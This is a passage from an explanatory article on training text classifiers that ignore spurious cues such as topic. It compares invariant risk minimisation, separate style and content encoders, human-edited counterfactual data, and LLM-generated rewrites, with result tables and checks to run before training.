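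In the second, they used the film reviews with planted actors' names. With λ at 100, accuracy on reviews with a misleading name rose from 57.4% to 67.1%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. The classifier also overcorrected, recognising positive reviews more often when they contained the "bad" actor's name. A weaker penalty, with λ at 10, kept overall accuracy level with ordinary training but removed only about a fifth of the names' effect.

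Results with naturally occurring sources are weaker. Grunenwald and colleagues cite two results from 2021. On WILDS, a collection of tests on real distribution shifts, IRM had no consistent advantage over ordinary training. In a study of MNLI by Dranker and colleagues, IRM helped little when the sources were MNLI's own genres, and more when the researchers constructed sources that differed in how common a known bias was. The crowd workers' habits, such as using negation to write contradictions, may have been much the same in every genre, which would explain why IRM helped little there. Dividing posts by forum will help only if the unwanted correlation differs between forums, and a developer can check this only for attributes they have thought of.

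### Separate encoders for style and content

A model can represent content separately from style instead of deleting it. Man, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution*, trained one encoder for style and another for content. They first trained the style encoder on 27.4 million documents by 1.3 million authors to place texts by the same person close together. The difficult comparisons were texts by other people with similar wording.

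In a second stage, a language model had to reconstruct each document from its style and content representations, so neither encoder had to capture all the information alone. The same model also judged whether pairs of style representations came from the same author and whether pairs of content representations covered similar topics, and it had to write an explanation for each judgement. To separate style from content, the pairs came from documents by one author on different topics or documents by different authors on similar topics.

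The hardest test used documents from five sources, including board-game reviews, news articles and technical questions. The model ranked candidate authors for each document. Mean reciprocal rank is the average, across documents, of one divided by the correct author's position, so first place counts as 1 and fourth place as 0.25. The table gives both measures as percentages.

| Model | Mean reciprocal rank | Right author in top eight |
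|---|---|---|
| Wegmann and colleagues' style representation | 10.1 | 16.0 |
| Best earlier model | 36.6 | 44.8 |
| First stage only | 41.2 | 52.7 |
| Both stages, one shared encoder | 44.5 | 58.3 |
| Both stages, separate encoders | 47.3 | 72.2 |

The comparison with earlier models mixes the effects of the design with those of a larger network and more data. The last two rows, which are a fairer test, show that separate encoders helped, especially in getting the right author into the top eight. On Amazon reviews, the first stage alone reached a mean reciprocal rank of 94.0, and the full model reached 97.0.

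These scores measure how well the model finds authors, not whether the style encoder ignores content. Man and colleagues assume that the two representations are independent for any given document, but both encoders process the same text, so both could still encode its topic. A test such as STEL-or-Content would measure more directly whether the style encoder does. The choice of training pairs is the main thing that discourages the style encoder from using content, so the method still depends on finding authors who write about more than one subject.

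## Can text be written or generated so that the attributes vary independently?

A developer can add combinations of attributes that are missing from the data, such as formal posts about hobbies, by paying people to write them or by generating them with a language model. Reweighting the existing examples can't supply these combinations, and erasing topic from a representation can also remove much of the formality.

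Suppose someone rewrites each of the 1,000 forum posts in the opposite style and keeps its topic. The 450 formal careers posts yield 450 informal ones, and the 50 informal careers posts yield 50 formal ones. Similarly, the 450 informal hobby posts yield 450 formal ones, and the 50 formal hobby posts yield 50 informal ones. Together, the originals and rewrites include 500 posts for each combination of topic and style, so topic no longer predicts formality.

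Rewriting also balances attributes that nobody has named. Any word that it doesn't change appears equally often with both labels, so "vineyard" stops predicting formality even if the developer never thought about wine. Reweighting by topic doesn't do this. But if the rewriting leaves a real sign of formality unchanged, that sign also stops predicting the label.

### Human editors

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton tried this with film reviews in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). They asked crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of each review while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and a rating of three stars to eight. Another put "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks, which made the praise sarcastic. Each edit took about five minutes and cost $0.65, so rewriting the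 1,000 forum posts at those rates would take about 83 hours and cost $650.

The table gives percentage accuracy for BERT and for a simple classifier that weighs individual words.

| Training reviews | Words: original | Words: edited | BERT: original | BERT: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
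| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The word classifier trained on original reviews performed at chance on edited ones. It had learned to associate "romantic" with praise and "horror" with complaints, among other things. The editors had no reason to change a film's genre, so these words lost their predictive value when the original and edited reviews were combined.

The last two rows use equal amounts of data. Replacing half of the original reviews with edited ones lowered each classifier's accuracy by less than two points on original reviews and raised it by 9 to 33 points on edited ones. Some of that gain may come from the classifiers learning the editors' habits, since the same pool of workers produced the edited test reviews. Results on text from other sites are better evidence. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from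 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Across five kinds of classifier and these three sources, the edited data helped in 14 of 15 comparisons.

### Features the editors left alone

The results were worse for sentence pairs. Kaushik and colleagues had also collected edits of about 1,700 pairs from SNLI, which made 8,300 pairs with the originals. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa separately on this set and on random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, then tested the models on MNLI. Training on the edited set gave better results than training on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than training on the random samples.

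Minimal edits repeat most of the original text, so the edited set contained only 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in an ordinary sample of the same size. Huang and colleagues also tested models on examples with "and false is not true" added to the second sentence of each pair, which leaves the correct label unchanged. Models trained on the edited set did worse on this test than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that writing a new example takes about as long as editing one, and they see no obvious value in paying crowd workers for such edits as training data.

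Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation, which the forum example can illustrate. Suppose the editors change a post's formality only by adding or removing contractions, and leave slang and sentence structure alone. Slang is then equally common under both labels, just like talk of careers, so neither helps predict the label, and the best classifier for this training data uses contractions alone. With the 75% reliability assumed earlier, it gets 75% of real posts right in every group. That is much better than the 42% from ordinary training in the rare groups, but worse than the 84% from a vote of all three cues.

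Joshi and He tested this by sorting the SNLI edits by type and training RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 1,400 pairs. The figures are percentage accuracy on edits of each type.

| Training pairs | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| With replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| With inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |
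| With replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 |

Training on replaced words helped on replaced words and hurt on the other types of edit in the table. Training on inserted words helped on insertions and deletions (69.8% against 65.8% on deletions) and hurt on the other types. Replaced phrases are a broader category that overlaps with replaced words. Training on them beat ordinary data on replaced and inserted words, but not on replaced phrases (75.3% against 76.8%). Accuracy on MNLI rose when Joshi and He mixed in more types of edit while keeping the number of pairs fixed. With all the types included, edited data beat ordinary data only in sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples.

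Edits can also strengthen an existing shortcut. Inserting "no" is an easy way to make one sentence contradict another, and Kaushik and colleagues list the word among the ten most frequent insertions for this change. Joshi and He found that pairs with a negation word were contradictions even more often in the edited data than in the original data. Models trained on the edited data were 55.7% accurate on MNLI pairs that contain negation but are not contradictions, compared with 63.3% for models trained on ordinary data.

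In partial defence of the method, Joshi and He report that Kaushik and colleagues showed in 2021 that corrupting the passages editors had changed harms a classifier more than corrupting other passages. Editors therefore find relevant words, though this doesn't show that they find enough. Another response is to stop requiring minimal changes. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated looser rewrites that still resembled the original review, and in some settings these improved sentiment classifiers more than human edits did. This fits the finding that variety among the edits matters. The criticism about data size also doesn't apply to the film-review gains, since that comparison used equal amounts of data. The method seems to work better for sentiment, where editors replace many different words, than for inference between sentences.

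### StyleDistance: 40 style features on random topics

Language models make it easy to generate both versions of a text from scratch. Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *StyleDistance*, used GPT-4 to generate training data for a style representation. They chose 40 features, including formal tone, active voice, contractions, emoji and sarcasm, and generated 100 pairs of sentences for each. The sentences in a pair are close paraphrases, but one has the feature and the other lacks it or has less of it.

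If the prompt doesn't specify a topic, a model might write formal sentences about business and informal ones about weekends. To avoid this, Patel and colleagues drew a random sentence from a large web corpus, had GPT-4 name its topic, and put that topic in the prompt. The prompt also specified a randomly chosen length, tense, point of view and sentence type.

Graduate students then judged whether the sentences had the intended style, with ten judging each item. Their judgements matched the intended label 92% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They agreed with one another only moderately (0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), perhaps because features like humour are subjective. They didn't judge whether the content stayed the same, but an automatic measure of similarity in meaning gave these pairs 0.88, the same as an earlier collection of natural sentence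 pairs.

The model learns from triplets, each with an anchor, a positive example and a negative example. The anchor and the positive share a feature but come from different paraphrase pairs, so their content differs. The negative lacks the feature and is a paraphrase of the anchor in half of the triplets and of the positive in the other half. The three sentences that illustrated STEL-or-Content would make a triplet for informality, with the casual question about the job as the anchor, the sentence about painting trains as the positive and the formal enquiry as the negative.

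With 90 training pairs per feature, there are 90 × 89 ways to choose an anchor and a positive, which makes about 320,000 triplets over the 40 features. Training minimises

$$L=\sum_{(a,p,n)}\max\Big(0,\;\|f(a)-f(p)\|^2-\|f(a)-f(n)\|^2+m\Big)$$

where f(a) is the representation of the anchor and m is a margin, here 0.1. The loss on a triplet is zero once the squared distance to the negative exceeds the squared distance to the positive by at least 0.1. If the distances are 0.30 to the positive and 0.25 to the negative, the loss is 0.15. A representation of content alone would put the anchor close to its own paraphrase and far from the sentence about trains, so it would have a high loss on such triplets.

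Patel and colleagues trained one version of RoBERTa on these triplets alone and another on an equal mix of these triplets and Wegmann and colleagues' Reddit triplets, which match posts by conversation. They compared both with the model trained only on Reddit. The table gives the share of STEL-or-Content items on which style outweighed content for each model.

| Training | Formality | Complexity | Digits for letters | Contractions | Emoji | Average |
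|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Reddit | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Reddit and synthetic | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Synthetic | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Synthetic, without the tested features | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Synthetic, also without related features | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

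The Reddit model's average of 0.22 is lower than the 0.42 reported earlier, probably because this average includes emoji and gives all five kinds of style equal weight. Even the best model matched texts by content rather than style in 69% of the trials on average. Synthetic data barely changed the result for formality, and most of the improvement came from contractions and from digits used in place of letters. In some of the training triplets, the negative is a paraphrase of the anchor. The test items have the same form, so part of the gain may come from training on that format.

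The last two rows measure how well the training carries over to features left out of it. Without examples of the tested features, the average fell to 0.22, no better than the Reddit model. Without related features either, it fell to 0.18. Patel and colleagues describe these models as retaining 65% and 50% of their performance, which matches the share of the gain over untrained RoBERTa that each model kept. The effect varied widely between features. Formality kept most of its score when only the tested features were missing, perhaps because other features overlap with it, but the score for contractions fell from 0.22 to zero. This method is therefore likely to teach the listed features and closely related ones, but not style in general.

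StyleDistance has had mixed results in authorship tests. *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) compared representations on four collections of emails and fiction. StyleDistance found the right author more often than the Reddit model on three of them (10.5% against 6.7%, 37.5% against 26.8%, and 60.1% against 58.0%) and less often on the fourth (48.3% against 54.6%). Another model, STAR, beat both on all four. This doesn't show that STAR is a better model of style, because topic also helps to identify authors in some collections of this kind.

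### Generated counterexamples for sentence pairs

Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, applied generation to the shortcuts in SNLI. The procedure first looks for pairs of adjacent words that predict a label. Each word pair w gets a score for each label l:

$$s(w,l)=\ln(n_{w,l})\,\ln\frac{P(l\mid w)}{P(l)}$$

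Here n is the number of times the word pair occurs with that label. "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in the second sentences, always in contradictions, and scores 8.26. "In the" is far more common, but only 42% of its occurrences are in contradictions, so it scores about 2.2. An older measure that uses n instead of its logarithm puts "in the" at the top of the list.

A language model then rewrites the first sentence of an example so that the label changes, and leaves the second unchanged. For instance, if the second sentence is "The boys are outside", the rewrite moves the boys' trampoline indoors. The suspicious words now occur equally often with two opposite labels. Two language models check each rewrite, and the procedure keeps only those both accept.

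This produced 14,631 rewrites for training. Román Jaimes fine-tuned ELECTRA-Small, a small relative of BERT, and measured consistency, the share of cases where the model gets both the original and its rewrite right.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary SNLI | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Then originals and rewrites only | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| Then the same with an equal number of random SNLI pairs | 88.4% | 81.0% |

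The random pairs, which the procedure redraws for each pass through the data, prevented most of the loss on ordinary examples without reducing the gain in consistency.

The gain in consistency is harder to interpret, because the test rewrites came from the same pipeline as the training rewrites, and one of the two judges was the model that wrote them. The judges were told to treat the first sentence as a complete description of the scene, so that anything it omits is absent. A classifier could raise its consistency by learning this convention, which would make it less accurate wherever the convention doesn't apply. The rewritten sentences could also contain new shortcuts. Two of the four published examples create a contradiction by adding "inside" or "alone", and human editors often inserted the same words for the same purpose. A test on MNLI, or on counterexamples written by people, would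 address these doubts.

Román Jaimes also didn't compare the rewrites with reweighting the existing pairs. "Nobody is" has no counterexamples to reweight, so generation has a clear advantage there. "Is sleeping" occurs 3,737 times, and about 14% of those aren't contradictions, so reweighting might do as well as generation with almost no extra work.

### Correlations and marks from the generator

Language models have tendencies that shape the text they generate, and some of these depend on the prompt. Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, asked ChatGPT for news articles on 26 subjects with a prompt that named only the subject. A location classifier assigned 68% of the articles to North America and 0.69% to Africa. When the prompts also set a random location, length, writing style and subtopic, the articles were more varied and classifiers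 trained on them did better. These attributed prompts matched the simple ones at 5% of the cost of querying ChatGPT. Even with these extra instructions, the generated articles had a much smaller vocabulary than real ones. Patel and colleagues took their random settings from this method.

A skew in location is only a confound if it differs between labels. If 68% of both formal and informal posts were set in North America, location wouldn't help a classifier predict formality. The risk is greater for attributes that tend to change with the requested style. A model that rewrites "hey, is that job still going?" formally may make it longer, more polite and less specific, and a classifier could then learn to detect length or politeness instead of formality. Specifying a random length in the prompt guards against the length confound, but this approach only helps with attributes that the prompt writer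 thought to vary.

Generated text also carries recognisable marks. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, found that classifiers trained on generated text tend to be more confident about other generated text than classifiers trained on real text are. From a classifier's answers to 200 queries, they could tell which kind it was with an average accuracy of 87%. The classifiers trained on generated text must therefore have learned something specific to it.

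Such marks can undo the balance. In the enlarged forum data, 90% of the 1,000 real posts follow the usual pairing of topic and style, and 90% of the 1,000 rewrites reverse it. A classifier that could always recognise a rewrite could use one topic rule for real posts and the opposite rule for rewrites, and be right 90% of the time on both. New posts on the forum are all real, so it would classify them exactly as the topic reader does.

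A classifier that recognises rewrites only some of the time can still partly rely on the shortcut. Kaushik and colleagues worried about this and trained BERT to tell original film reviews from edited ones, which it did with 77.3% accuracy. If a classifier could do the same with forum posts, and made both kinds of error equally often, 72% of the careers posts it classified as unedited would be formal. The topic's weight in the log-odds calculation would fall from 2.20 to 0.94 instead of to zero, so it would still count almost as much as a style cue. A network may not learn such a complicated rule. BERT's gains on text from Amazon, Twitter and Yelp, all of it unedited, suggest that it mostly didn't.

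Training only on generated text removes this problem, since every example then carries the marks. Patel and colleagues' model, trained this way, scored highest on natural test sentences. But the classifier then learns formality as it appears in generated text, which may differ from how people on the forum write.

### Styles that can't change alone

Some features can't be changed without changing something else. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that sarcasm is hard to remove without changing the content. They also acknowledge that a sentence may need some of its articles, so their negative examples have fewer articles rather than none. Kaushik and colleagues' editors used sarcasm to reverse the sentiment of a review, which would make those edits useless for training a sentiment classifier to ignore sarcasm.

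The problem may be more general. Miralles-González and colleagues cite one study that found that many supposedly topic-neutral features of style correlate with topic, and another that found it difficult to transfer style without altering content. A rewrite can usually change formality or contractions and keep nearly all the meaning. But when the attribute is sarcasm, humour or offensive language, the language model may change different parts of the meaning in different texts unless the developer specifies which part may change.

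### Checks before training

A developer can find many of these faults before training on the new text:

1. **Set aside real exceptions for testing.** The forum data contain 100 real posts that break the usual pairing. Rewriting only the other 900 would still give 450 posts in each group, so all 100 could go into the test set. However, every exception in the training data would then be a rewrite, which makes any recognisable mark more dangerous. Keeping half of the real exceptions for training is a reasonable compromise.
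2. **Have people read a sample of the pairs.** They should judge whether the style changed and, separately, whether the meaning stayed the same, without knowing which version is the rewrite. A language model can screen the rest, but preferably not the one that wrote them.
3. **Compare the labels on everything that should match.** Within the generated posts, a classifier that sees only length, punctuation or place names should do little better than chance at predicting formality. Gardner and colleagues' test for single words can list the words that the generator favours under each label.
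4. **Try to tell generated posts from real ones.** If a simple classifier does this easily, the developer should change the prompts, give the generator real posts to imitate, or avoid relying on a mixture of the two kinds.

Two further comparisons each require training another classifier. The first is trained on the same number of generated posts, but in the original 90:10 pairing. If it does equally well on the real exceptions, the gain came from the extra text and not from making topic and formality independent. The second is trained on the original 1,000 posts with weights, which takes very little effort to try.
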